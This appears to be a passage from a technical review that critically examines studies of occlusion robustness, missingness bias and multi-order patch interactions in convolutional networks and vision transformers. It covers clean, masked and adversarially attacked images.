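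DeiT's heavier augmentation (alteration of the training images) is an obvious confounder. Naseer and colleagues left out this augmentation when they trained networks on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which provides a partial check. DeiT was still more robust to hidden patches than a ResNet-50 trained on the same kind of images. Augmentation does have an effect, though. *MixPro* (2023) changed how DeiT-S's training combines images and their labels, and the network became more accurate at every level of occlusion, with the hidden patches again filled with zeros.

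### Wrong answers that follow the mask

In April 2022, Jain and colleagues examined how often a network misclassifies images and which wrong classes it predicts. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with the same random crops and horizontal flips, and tested them on 10,000 ImageNet images. In the main comparison, they blacked out 16×16-pixel patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

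When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches covering half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions became concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly across the classes. The researchers also used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to measure how close in meaning each changed prediction was to the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture. When ViT-S's prediction changed, the new class tended to be related to the original.

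They call this distortion missingness bias. When they hid the least important regions first, ResNet-50's predictions still changed quickly, although they ranked importance with a ResNet-50 heat map, which they describe as only a rough guide. Filling the hidden regions with mean colour, random colours or noise gave results much like black, while blur reduced the bias without removing it. VGG-16, InceptionV3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations also showed the bias.

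The main comparison changes both the network and the way patches are hidden. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues separate the two by also blacking out patches for ViT-S. The bias affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, though more than when its tokens were dropped. Token dropping therefore explains only part of the advantage. The rest must come from the transformer or from remaining differences in training, such as the optimiser.

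They then retrained both networks with half the patches removed at random. ResNet-50 now kept its original predictions with many more patches removed, while ViT-S behaved much as before. A convolutional network can therefore learn to tolerate black squares, so it is hard to attribute the 0.1% figure to convolution itself. However, the retrained ResNet-50 may also have learned to use different evidence.

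Missingness bias also affects heat maps. The explanation method LIME hides many random sets of regions in an image and fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which regions are visible. Each region's weight is its importance value. Jain and colleagues used 1,000 random sets per image, made maps with eight different filler colours, and compared the regions rated most important. For ResNet-50, maps of the same image made with two different colours agreed little better than random maps would. ViT-S with dropped tokens uses no filler colour, so its maps agree by construction, and this agreement is not evidence that they are accurate.

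A more informative test removes the highest-ranked regions and records how soon the prediction changes. Each network was tested with four maps: its own, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ViT-S, its own map changed predictions soonest, followed by the copy's map, while the ResNet-50 map and the random one had little effect. On ResNet-50, all four did about equally well, so hiding regions evidently mattered more than which regions were hidden. After ResNet-50 was retrained on masked images, its own map worked best.

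### Patch size and the token grid

DeiT's tokens are 16 pixels wide. If an experimenter hides 16-pixel patches on the same grid, every token is either fully visible or fully hidden. In ResNet-50, by contrast, kernels slide across the edges of the filler and mix it with visible content. Larger patches also line up with DeiT's tokens if their width is a multiple of 16. On Jiang and colleagues' 7×7 grid, each 32-pixel patch covers exactly four tokens.

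A grid of 256 patches doesn't line up with DeiT's tokens. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each patch is 14 pixels wide, and most patches overlap four tokens. Hiding one patch leaves up to four tokens partly blank, with an edge inside each. The two kinds of study therefore give the transformer different kinds of input, so the choice of grid could explain a disagreement between their results.

Naseer and colleagues found that transformers' advantage over ResNet-50 depends only partly on whether the hidden patches line up with the transformers' tokens. Transformers did better on a 7×7 grid, which lines up with their tokens, than on grids that cut across them. But they still outperformed ResNet-50 on an 8×8 grid, when masks were shifted off the token grid, and when individual pixels were hidden. ViT-L, which has over 300 million weights and was trained without DeiT's augmentation, lost a lot of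 accuracy when the masks were shifted. The gap between the two families shrank considerably on a 4×4 grid, probably because such large patches can remove every trace of the object.

Token dropping has its own problem with misaligned patches. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of it should be hidden. The extra area this removes can be large with 14-pixel patches, though they describe it as slight. Each token overlaps four such patches and is kept only if all four are visible. When a random half of the patches is hidden, about 6% of tokens are kept. Computing interactions on a 16×16 grid by dropping DeiT's tokens would therefore remove nearly the whole picture at most orders.

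### How filler can produce interactions

Suppose a network ignores the content of the picture, and its score drops by 0.1 for every side on which a visible patch touches a hidden one. Showing only one of two neighbouring patches creates a boundary between them, but showing both or neither does not. All their other boundaries cancel in the formula for $D$, so the pair has an interaction of 0.2 in every context. The profile for neighbouring pairs is therefore flat and positive, even though the network has combined no evidence.

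The amount of filler can also matter. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report that the severity of missingness bias is strongly correlated with the share of features removed. If each hidden patch lowered the score by the same number of points, these losses would cancel in $D$. But suppose hiding any one patch lowers the score by 3 points and hiding any two lowers it by 4, because a little filler causes most of the loss. Every pair then has an interaction of 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 at the last order, whatever the two patches contain. The average of these interactions over pairs is the bend in the curve of mean score described earlier, and here it comes from the filler alone.

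These cases raise the objection that interaction profiles may not describe how a network sees ordinary images. If ResNet-50 fails on masked images because they are unlike anything in its training, its low-order interactions describe that failure rather than its use of an intact photograph. The problem may extend far beyond low orders. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out a quarter of a picture left ResNet-50's predictions largely unrelated to it. In a picture of 256 patches, at least a quarter is hidden in all four runs at every order up to 190. Strength profiles are relative, so a distortion at these orders would also change the apparent strength at the others.

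If the objection is right, ResNet and Swin may combine evidence in the same way on intact photographs even though their profiles differ. The crossword puzzles and the shrunken pictures support the objection well for ResNet-50 with black filler. The objection is weaker for a network that still gives sensible answers on masked images.

Robustness to missing parts is arguably itself a fact about how a network uses evidence. When a branch covers part of a bird, a network that still recognises the bird must be able to do so from what remains visible. Jiang and colleagues point out that compositional and disjunctive networks can both do this. Sufficient explanations are also defined by a network's predictions on partly hidden images, so a result about them isn't false just because such images are unfamiliar to the network.

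This reply applies to claims about how a network behaves with a stated filler, such as the claim that DeiT-S can classify most ImageNet pictures from a random half of their patches, but not to the claim that ResNet-50 adds up local cues when the whole picture is visible. It also may not apply to other ways of covering part of a picture. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found DeiT more robust than ResNet to patches with natural corruptions but much easier to fool with patches an attacker had optimised, so changing what replaces a patch can reverse the ranking of the two families.

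### Attempts to find a faithful baseline

Some researchers fill the gap with plausible content, either by averaging the network's output over many likely replacements or by having a generative model paint in the missing region. The result looks more like a photograph, but the filling may restore the evidence that the experimenter wanted to remove. Suppose the generative model always adds a wing when the head is visible, and a head when the wing is visible. A network that requires both parts would then give its full score with either one visible, just as a network that needs only one of them would.

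The choice of filler therefore partly determines which patches count as sufficient. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), which trains networks to output their own sufficient sets of features, defines three kinds of sufficiency by how the remaining features are replaced: with fixed values, with values sampled from a distribution conditioned on the visible features, or with values chosen by an adversarial attack. A set of patches that is enough to preserve the prediction against a grey background may not be enough when an attacker controls the rest of the image.

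Another approach is to train the network on masked images so that they become familiar. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in RemOve And Retrain, but acknowledged that the retrained network is a substitute for the one under study, so findings about it may not hold for the original. That matters less when masking is part of the network's normal operation. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a classifier on images covered by pairs of the masks that its defence uses. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) generates a mask before classification, so it is clear what information the classifier received. Its masks identify features that are enough for the prediction, but not every feature that contributed to it.

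Token dropping is sometimes presented as a complete solution. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias and gives several pictures that vision transformers classify correctly while ResNet-50 fails. A few examples can't establish that. Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies, including a ViT modified to ignore masked regions, using this measure of bias:

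$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after masking. If a network classifies half of complete brain scans as healthy but 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.37. The measure doesn't detect changes that cancel out, so it stays at zero if equal numbers of predictions switch in each direction.

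Their own remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs. It multiplies the class scores by a matrix and adds an offset, both chosen so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the original prediction on the complete one. On medical images with black patches, a ViT often predicted "healthy" with the tumour still in view, so a transformer can also show the bias when it receives filler. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining or the modified ViT did, and it also improved accuracy on masked images. A linear correction can't add information about the picture, so the uncorrected outputs must already have contained evidence that the bias obscured.

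This suggests that some of ResNet-50's failure might be equally superficial, but Sridhar and colleagues did not test any convolutional networks. Their correction is also harder to fit on ImageNet, where it needs about a million parameters to handle 1,000 classes. They warn that a correction this large may overfit, and suggest a simpler one that rescales each class score separately. Comparing ResNet's and Swin's interaction profiles before and after such a correction would directly test how much of the difference comes from missingness bias.

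## Interactions on clean images

Convolutional networks and vision transformers have similarly shaped interaction profiles. In December 2025, Deng and colleagues reported that both families have strong interactions at low and high orders and weak ones at middle orders. They tested the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNets of four depths, and the transformers ViT, DeiT, Swin, PVT (which shrinks its grid in stages, as Swin does) and TNT (which runs a small transformer inside each token). Interactions were typically strong below 10% and above 90% of the maximum order, and much weaker near 50%. Networks for text, tables and 3D point clouds had the same U-shaped profile.

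Deng and colleagues first described the pattern in 2021, in convolutional networks and in networks that classify table rows. For an ImageNet profile, they sampled 50 correctly classified images from different classes, 200 pairs of patches per image, and 100 random contexts per pair at each of 13 orders. In tests with AlexNet and VGG-16, repeating the sampling changed the interaction strengths by less than 10% on average. The U shape remained when they normalised each image separately, so a few images with very large interactions don't explain it.

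Paired patches were at most two patches apart, because neighbours tend to interact more strongly. On a 16×16 grid, this rule excludes at least 92% of all pairs. If a bird fills the image, its head and tail never form a pair. Attention over the whole image and a 3×3 kernel differ most in how they connect distant parts of the image, so the rule may exclude the pairs on which the two families differ. It also favours patches that share an edge, where filler alone can produce an interaction.

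Deng and colleagues conclude from weak middle orders that networks get little information from a half-visible picture, while people get a lot. They illustrate the contrast with a picture of a horse but don't test any people. The conclusion about networks doesn't follow either. The imaginary network that adds up head, wing and tail gains the same amount from each region whatever else is visible, so it has no interactions at any order. Weak middle orders could therefore mean that a network mostly adds up evidence when half the picture is visible, or that its interactions cancel out when averaged over contexts.

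### A theorem about learning

Deng and colleagues explain the U shape by how training changes a network's weights. Each step changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the score on the complete picture. That score is a sum of single-patch terms and interactions, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, including one component for each pair of patches at each order. The component of order $m$ for patches $i$ and $j$ is the average gradient of $D(i,j,S)$ over all contexts $S$ of size $m$, multiplied by the weight of that order in the score.

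They then make three assumptions. The gradients of $D$ average to zero over pairs and contexts, they have the same spread $\sigma$ at every order, and the gradients for different contexts are independent. Averaging $k$ independent quantities divides their spread by $\sqrt{k}$, so the typical size of a component, which they call the learning strength, is

$$F^{(m)} = c\,\sigma\cdot\frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}}$$

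where $c$ is the same for every order. The binomial coefficient counts the contexts. It is 1 at order 0 and at order $n-2$, and very large in between. Deng and colleagues conclude that middle orders are hard to learn because the gradients from so many different contexts cancel.

Dividing by the value at order 0 removes $c$ and $\sigma$ and leaves a curve that depends only on $n$, not on whether the network uses convolution or attention. If the theorem is right, it explains why the two families have similar profiles, but not any difference between them.

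However, the formula does not produce a symmetrical U. At order $n-2$, the learning strength is only $1/(n-1)$ of its value at order 0, which is 0.4% for 256 patches. The curve also falls much too fast. At order 13, about 5% of the maximum order, it is already down to $2\times10^{-11}$ of its starting value, whereas the measured strength is still high. Deng and colleagues therefore replace $n$ with a smaller number $n'$, arguing that the features inside a network are highly redundant. They report that the theoretical and measured curves then match closely.

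The table gives the formula's values for several choices of $n'$, relative to order 0.

| Assumed number of inputs | Weakest order | Last order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 256 | about $10^{-38}$ | 0.004 |

A smaller $n'$ raises the last order but also fills in the dip, which has gone by $n'=6$. For the last order to be half as strong as order 0, $n'$ would have to be 3, and then there are only two orders and no middle. The formula can therefore fit a profile that is much stronger at its low end, but not one with two ends of similar height. (Deng and colleagues noticed that high orders were stronger for table rows than for images and suggested that the table tasks depend on them more. The formula would predict this anyway, since a row has only 10 or 12 entries.)

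The need for $n'$ probably comes from the assumption of independence. Two random contexts that each contain half of the other patches have about half of their patches in common, so their gradients are unlikely to be independent. If the gradients for different contexts have a correlation of $\rho$, the average over $k$ contexts has a spread of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

At the middle order, the number of contexts $k$ is more than $10^{75}$. Under independence, the spread would shrink by a factor of more than $10^{37}$, but a correlation of 1% limits the reduction to a factor of 10, however large $k$ is.

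Deng and colleagues checked the zero-mean assumption on the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, using 10 images, 10 pairs and 1,000 contexts, and found averages close to zero. But they pooled all pairs and contexts, so the check does not test independence. The pooled average could be zero even if one pair had consistently positive gradients and another had consistently negative ones.

The same measurements contradict the assumption of equal spread. After 40 passes through the training data, the spread along the main direction was 0.40 with 5% of the patches as context, 0.87 with 50% and 1.55 with 95%. Deng and colleagues call this difference negligible compared with the effect of the binomial coefficient. That holds for 256 inputs but not for 10, where the largest coefficient is 70 and its square root is about 8. Correcting for the unequal spread would help their theory, because it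 would raise the last order from 0.11 to roughly 0.4.

A more basic problem with treating these components as things a network learns is that each one depends on the filler, although their sum, the gradient of the score on the complete picture, does not. Using black filler patches instead of grey ones would change the components but not the training step. The size of a component therefore depends partly on how the researchers divide up the step, and a small component doesn't show that training neglects that order.

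### How averaging can produce the dip

Interaction strength itself could have a U shape across orders regardless of learning, because averaging over contexts can cancel interactions of opposite sign at every order except the first and last, which have only one context each.

Suppose that the head and wing together add 1 point to the score when the tail is hidden and take away 1 point when it is visible, whatever else is in view. The interaction then has a size of 1 in every context. In a picture of 256 patches, where head, wing and tail are one patch each, the tail is visible in $m/254$ of the contexts at order $m$, so the average is

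$$I^{(m)} = 1-\frac{2m}{254}$$

This quantity is 1 at order 0, about 0.8 at order 25, zero at order 127 and −1 at order 254. Its absolute value forms a V with equally high ends. The head and wing interact as strongly with half of the picture visible (order 127) as with all of it visible, but a strength profile shows their interaction as zero at that order.

Averaging can also produce a gradual dip at middle orders without one patch controlling the sign. Two random contexts of 13 patches differ at about 25 positions, as do two of 241 patches, while two of 127 patches differ at about 127. If an interaction tends to be similar in similar pictures, its values will agree more at low and high orders than at middle orders, so less of them will cancel in the average. This would produce high strength over a range of low and high orders, as Deng and colleagues observed, in either family of networks.

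Even when the true average is zero, an estimate from 100 contexts is slightly above or below zero, and taking the absolute value makes either error count as positive strength. This bias is about 8% of the spread between single contexts. The stability test can't detect it, because every repetition of the sampling has it. The real dip may therefore be deeper than the measured one.

The cancellation that Cheng and colleagues measured in ResNets shows that averaging weakens middle-order interactions more than low-order ones, but it doesn't show how much of the dip would remain without this cancellation. The same measurement on DeiT or Swin would show whether their dips have the same cause.

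Deng and colleagues also found the U shape as early as the tenth pass through the training data, and they take its persistence as a sign that it comes from how networks learn. But a U shape caused by averaging would also persist. A network with random weights is a better control, since a U shape there couldn't come from learning.

### Kernel size, attention and gating

Some researchers have used order profiles to compare the two families and design new networks. *MogaNet* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured profiles for convolutional networks with different kernel sizes and for several transformers, using code from Deng and colleagues. They divided each image into a 14×14 grid, which matches DeiT's tokens. According to their analysis, small kernels favour low orders, while self-attention favours low and high orders.

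They suggest that DeiT's strong high-order interactions come from attention over the whole image. But an interaction's order doesn't measure distance, and SLaK, a convolutional network with 51×51 kernels, still had weak middle orders.

Li and colleagues built MogaNet to strengthen middle-order interactions without using attention. The network runs convolutions with three different spans in parallel, then multiplies their output by a second set of features calculated from the same input. This multiplication, called gating, adjusts how much of each feature passes through based on the image, which gives a convolutional network some of attention's dependence on content. Another module redistributes information among the features at each position.

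When Li and colleagues added these modules to a plain convolutional baseline, its middle-order interactions became relatively stronger and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.4%, while the network grew only from 23 to 25 million weights. MogaNet also had stronger middle-order interactions than DeiT and SLaK. The interaction profile therefore depends on more than whether a network uses convolution or attention, and a single DeiT or ResNet can't represent all vision transformers or convolutional networks.

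This comparison controls for training better than most because MogaNet's recipe is close to DeiT's. Both use 300 passes through the data, the same optimiser, and CutMix and Random Erasing augmentation, so both networks trained on partly hidden objects. Testing the claim about small kernels requires the same control.

The reasoning behind the design is weaker than the result. Li and colleagues assign convolutions with short, medium and long spans to low, middle and high orders, which again treats order as distance. They also say middle-order interactions are more useful for telling classes apart, and suggest that this explains MogaNet's efficiency. The experiment can't establish that, because the new modules changed both the interaction profile and the accuracy at once. When Deng and colleagues trained networks to favour middle orders, five out of six were slightly less accurate than the same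 networks trained normally.

### Signed interactions in ResNet-18 and Swin-T

Sumiyasu and colleagues found similar strength profiles in two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti. Differences appeared when the researchers kept the sign of each interaction.

They followed the sampling scheme of Deng and colleagues, with 50 ImageNet images from different classes, 200 pairs of nearby patches per image and up to 100 contexts per pair. But they plotted the interactions from individual contexts instead of averaging over them, showing the median and interquartile range at each order. Differences between their networks therefore can't be caused by interactions cancelling across contexts.

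On correctly classified images, ResNet-18 and Swin-T had similar median interactions. They differed most clearly at order 0, where the input contains only the two patches and filler. The middle half of Swin-T's interactions was entirely positive, while ResNet-18's ranged from negative to positive. Sumiyasu and colleagues conclude that Swin-T makes more use of local cooperation between patches, and they suggest this may partly explain its higher accuracy.

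They then compared these results with those for clean images that each network had misclassified. ResNet-18's interactions barely changed, but Swin-T's low-order interactions, especially at order 0, were now mostly negative. Sumiyasu and colleagues infer that patches cooperate in much the same way in ResNet-18 whether or not its prediction is right, while Swin-T lacks helpful local cooperation on the images it misclassifies.

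Of the two transformers, only Swin-T showed this pattern. DeiT-Ti's low-order interactions showed no distinct difference between correctly classified and misclassified images, so attention alone evidently isn't enough to produce the pattern. Swin-T's windows and shrinking grid make it more like a convolutional network than DeiT-Ti is. AlexNet behaved like ResNet-18. The DeiT-Ti results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the pattern is a striking difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks.

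Other differences between the networks could explain it. Swin-T is the most accurate of the four, so its errors come from a smaller and probably harder set of images. Li and colleagues list Swin-T's accuracy as 81.3%, compared with 74.1% for DeiT's smallest version and 71.5% for ResNet-18. Sumiyasu and colleagues also took the convolutional networks and the transformers from different collections of pretrained models, so the two groups may differ in training as well as architecture.

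Order 0 is also a strange place to look for evidence about how a network recognises photographs. Two patches out of 256 make up less than 1% of the picture, and the rest is filler. All 200 pairs from an image share the same blank-picture score, which enters the formula for every one of them. Suppose that a blank picture gives the true class a score of −6, and that revealing any one or two patches lowers it to −7, whatever they contain. Every pair then has an interaction of

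$$D = [-7 + (-6)] - [-7 + (-7)] = 1$$

The values are all positive even though the content of the patches does not affect the network's score. If revealing patches instead raised the score from −7 to −6, every interaction would be −1.

Swin-T may simply respond to a nearly blank picture differently from ResNet-18. This explains the contrast within Swin-T less convincingly, because the network and the filler are the same for both sets of images. The first few patches would have to tend to raise the true-class scores of the misclassified images and lower those of the correctly classified images. With about 50 images in a set, that could happen by chance or because some classes are harder than others. Showing Swin-T patches from unrelated photographs, while still recording the score for the original class, would test whether the patches' content matters.

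The shaded ranges in the plots show how much the interactions vary between pairs, contexts and images. They don't show how much the contrast would change with another 50 images, so they don't settle how reliable it is. There are 10,000 values at order 0, but the 200 from each image aren't independent. The finding is best treated as an observation about one Swin-T that needs repeating on more images.

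### Which orders carry the prediction

Neither the U-shaped profiles nor the signed results show which orders a prediction mainly depends on. In the decomposition of the score, order $m$ contributes $n-1-m$ times the average signed interaction over all pairs. With 256 patches, an average of 0.1 at order 0 would contribute 25.5 points of log-odds, whereas raising a probability from 5% to 95% takes about 6. Other orders or the single-patch terms would have to offset such a contribution, so it couldn't be read as a share of the evidence.

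We can't tell from the Swin-T results whether its order-0 contribution is that large. Sumiyasu and colleagues plot medians, but the decomposition uses means, which a few very strong interactions can change. They also sampled only nearby pairs. If those pairs had an average interaction of 0.1 and all other pairs had no interaction, order 0 would contribute at most about 2 points.

The weights fall as the order rises, but weak middle orders may still matter because there are so many of them. The 203 orders between the lowest 26 and the highest 26 have 80% of the total weight. If each is only a quarter as strong as the orders at either end, the product of strength and weight for the middle orders is slightly more than for the lowest 26 and about 18 times as much as for the highest 26. These products are upper limits, since positive and negative interactions offset each other in the actual score,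 but they show that a dip in strength doesn't prove that middle orders contribute little.

To find the actual contributions, researchers would need either signed means over all pairs or the curve of mean score against the number of visible patches, which contains the same information. Either would describe only one network with one filler. Deng and colleagues got broadly similar accuracy from convolutional networks trained to favour low, middle or high orders, so networks with quite different profiles can apparently reach the same answers.

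## Interactions on adversarial and corrupted images

Adversarial perturbations mainly change high-order interactions, according to experiments that Ren and colleagues ran on convolutional networks in 2021. They tested ResNets of three depths, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16 on ImageNet, as well as PointNet++, a network for 3D point clouds. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack much like the iterative method described earlier, and limited the perturbations to 32 of the 255 brightness levels.

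Perturbations of the same size can damage some networks much more than others, so Ren and colleagues matched perturbations by the damage they did rather than by size. In the untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as a success, each perturbation lowered the network's pre-softmax output for the true class by about 8 points.

Ren and colleagues then averaged the signed interactions at each order, on normal and attacked images. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the average at order 0.95n, with 95% of the patches as context, fell from 0.01 on normal images to −0.059 on attacked ones. The averages below half the maximum order fell only a little. When they used the score of the wrong class instead, the high-order interactions rose. In ordinarily trained networks, the high orders still accounted for most of the damage after they multiplied each change by its weight in the score, even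 though low orders have much larger weights.

The choice of output doesn't explain the result either. Ren and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability, which flattens out as a network approaches certainty. If anything, this flattening makes interactions on confidently classified clean images more negative, which would weaken the reported effect.

### The partial proof

Ren and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why high orders should be more sensitive. They replace the score with the entropy $H(Y\mid X_S)$, which measures how uncertain the class $Y$ remains, on average over images, once the patches in $S$ are known. Putting this into the definition of an interaction gives

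$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \underset{|S|=m}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\bigl[MI(X_i;Y\mid X_S) - MI(X_i;Y\mid X_S,X_j)\bigr]$$

where $MI$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing patch $i$ reduces the uncertainty about the class. The interaction is therefore what patch $i$ reveals about the class without patch $j$, minus what it reveals with $j$ already visible. Since a high-order interaction has a larger context, Ren and colleagues argue, its context contains more of the perturbation and it suffers more.

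The equation is correct, but it doesn't involve attacks, and the inference from a larger context to greater sensitivity is informal. The same perturbed context appears in all four scores that make up $D(i,j,S)$. If each perturbed patch lowered the score by a fixed amount, these losses would cancel and the interaction would not change at any order.

The switch to entropy causes a second problem. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the switch and argue that entropy roughly falls as the score of the true class rises. This is reasonable for normal images, but a successful attack can make a network certain of the wrong class, leaving both entropy and the true-class score low. The approximation is therefore least reliable on the images they use the proof to explain.

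### Adversarial training and networks trained for low orders

Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify attacked versions of its training images. Ren and colleagues found that attacks on networks trained this way still changed high-order interactions, but low- and middle-order interactions accounted for more of the damage than in ordinary networks.

Ren and colleagues base their explanation on the ratio that Cheng and colleagues used to measure cancellation, which is close to 1 if a pair of patches affects the score in the same direction in every context. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially at low orders. Ren and colleagues conclude that these networks learn low-order interactions specific to one class, which makes it hard for an attacker to assemble a bicycle out of the parts of a peacock. But the ratio only measures whether a pair affects one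 class's score consistently, and the same pair could affect the scores of several other classes just as consistently.

In another experiment, they removed a random share of the pixels from misclassified adversarial images and filled each gap with the average of the surrounding pixels, on the theory that this destroys high-order interactions. With 10% of the pixels replaced, ResNet-18 classified 20% of the images correctly again, and with 30% replaced it classified 44% correctly. Hiding a single large square covering a quarter of the picture corrected only 7%. But replacing pixels with the average of their neighbours also blurs the image slightly, and blur removes fine perturbations whatever order of interaction they affect. Each attack had also stopped as soon as it succeeded, so the images may have been only barely misclassified. The experiment shows convincingly that such attacks are fragile,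 but it doesn't show that high-order interactions are the reason.

In December 2025, Deng and colleagues tested the link more directly. They trained versions of two small networks, MLP-5 and MLP-8, to favour low-, middle- or high-order interactions, then measured their robustness to PGD attacks. The networks classify rows of the Census and Commercial datasets, not images. The table gives their accuracy under attack.

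| Training | Census, MLP-5 | Census, MLP-8 | Commercial, MLP-5 | Commercial, MLP-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orders | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Normal | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Middle orders | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| High orders | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions support robustness and that vulnerability comes mainly from high-order ones. The first and last rows fit this conclusion well, but the middle rows do not. Normal networks have stronger high-order interactions than networks trained for middle orders, yet the normal networks resisted the attack better in all four tests.

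The training may also change more than the order. To produce a low-order network, Deng and colleagues penalise confident predictions based on the difference

$$v(N) - \frac{1}{0.7}\,\underset{|S|=0.7n}{\mathrm{mean}}\,v(S)$$

If a network only adds up its inputs and has a blank score of zero, a random 70% of the inputs gives 70% of the full score on average. The difference is then zero for every class, which minimizes the penalty. This training therefore pushes a network towards adding up its evidence when the input is nearly complete, which could plausibly make its predictions harder to overturn with small changes. The penalty behind the high-order networks trains a network to make uncertain predictions when much of its input is hidden, which may well make it fragile in other ways too. The tables and the small networks provide little evidence about ResNet or Swin.

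### ResNet-18 and Swin-T under attack

Sumiyasu and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers in 2022. They attacked the clean photographs that each network had classified correctly, then repeated their analysis of interactions. ResNet-18 had strongly negative interactions between orders 0.8n and 1.0n. In Swin-T, the interactions shifted only slightly towards negative values, and from middle to high orders the middle half lay almost evenly on both sides of zero. AlexNet behaved like ResNet-18, and DeiT-Ti behaved much like Swin-T, so the interactions differed by network family on attacked images but not on clean ones.

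Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that the smaller shift may explain why Swin-T is more robust. The table shows how often their attack succeeded at each limit.

| Limit on the perturbation (of 255 levels) | ResNet-18 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65.2% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 4 and 16 | 100% | 100% |

Swin-T was more robust only against very small perturbations. The interaction analysis used a limit of 16, at which both networks failed every time, so a difference between their interactions on those images can't explain why Swin-T sometimes withstands a perturbation 64 times smaller. The advantage also isn't necessarily due to attention. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) cites a comparison that used the same training set-up for both families and found similar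 robustness.

A success rate of 100% also doesn't show how far each network's score fell. Unlike Ren and colleagues, Sumiyasu and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation rather than the drop in score. If the attack lowered ResNet-18's score twice as far as Swin-T's but otherwise acted in the same way, all the changes in ResNet-18's average interactions would be twice as large as Swin-T's.

### How much of the shift restates the wrong answer

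A successful attack gives the true class a low score on the complete picture, and this alone forces some of the terms that make up the score to fall. Let $G$ be the drop in the full-image score, $g$ the average drop in what a single patch adds to a blank picture, and $d^{(m)}$ the average drop in the interactions of order $m$. The blank picture is the same for clean and attacked images, so the decomposition of the score gives

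$$G = n\,g + \sum_{m=0}^{n-2}(n-1-m)\,d^{(m)}$$

Which orders of interaction fall under attack depends on the curve of mean score against the number of visible patches, not on the formula alone. The average interaction at each order equals the bend in this curve at the corresponding point. The drop in interactions at order $m$ is therefore the bend in the gap between the clean and attacked curves. If the gap widens by the same amount with every patch, it has no bend, and the average interactions stay the same at every order, however wrong the final answer is. High-order interactions fall if the gap stays small while many patches are hidden and then widens quickly when few remain hidden.

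The high-order shift in ResNet-18 therefore combines the fact that the attack works on the complete picture, which was known in advance, with the observation that the attack does much less damage when part of the picture is hidden. The second part is a real finding, and it agrees with the experiment in which replacing 10% of the pixels undid a fifth of the attacks. But it concerns mean scores and provides no evidence about which patches act together. In particular, it doesn't show that attacks create spurious "global shapes and textures", as Sumiyasu and colleagues put it. (The identity applies only approximately to their plots, which show medians for nearby pairs.)

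Misclassification alone evidently doesn't cause the shift, since ResNet-18's interactions barely changed on clean images that it misclassified. However, its score on those images may have been only slightly too low, while an attack can push the score far lower than it would be in any ordinary mistake.

According to the formula, the score for an image with 256 patches drops by 8 points if there is a fall of 0.023 at each of the 26 highest orders, 0.0013 at each of the 26 lowest, or 0.00025 at every order. Swin-T's failures may therefore come from changes spread over many orders, each too small to notice on a plot.

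The filler could even cause this difference between Swin-T and ResNet-18. Suppose one network tolerates filler and another can't recognise anything until 80% of the patches are visible. Suppose also that both score −7 on a blank picture, 5 on the complete clean picture and −11 on the complete attacked picture.

| Patches visible | Tolerant, clean | Tolerant, attacked | Intolerant, clean | Intolerant, attacked |
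|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| 40% | −2.2 | −8.6 | −7 | −7 |
| 80% | 2.6 | −10.2 | −7 | −7 |
| 90% | 3.8 | −10.6 | −1 | −9 |
| 100% | 5 | −11 | 5 | −11 |

Both networks lose 16 points under the attack. The tolerant network's curves are straight lines, so its average interactions are zero at every order on both clean and attacked images. The intolerant network's curves bend at 80%, where its average interaction with 256 patches is about 0.23 on clean images and −0.08 on attacked ones. Its clean and attacked curves can't separate before 80%, because the network has no correct answer below that point for the attack to change.

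The example is plausible, since ResNet-50's accuracy fell to chance when Naseer and colleagues blacked out half the patches, while Swin's fell less. However, if ResNet-18 and Swin-T differed this sharply, their interactions on correctly classified clean images should also differ at high orders, and Sumiyasu and colleagues found similar medians there. Plotting the mean scores of both networks on clean and attacked images, with attacks adjusted to do equal damage, would show how much of the contrast remains.

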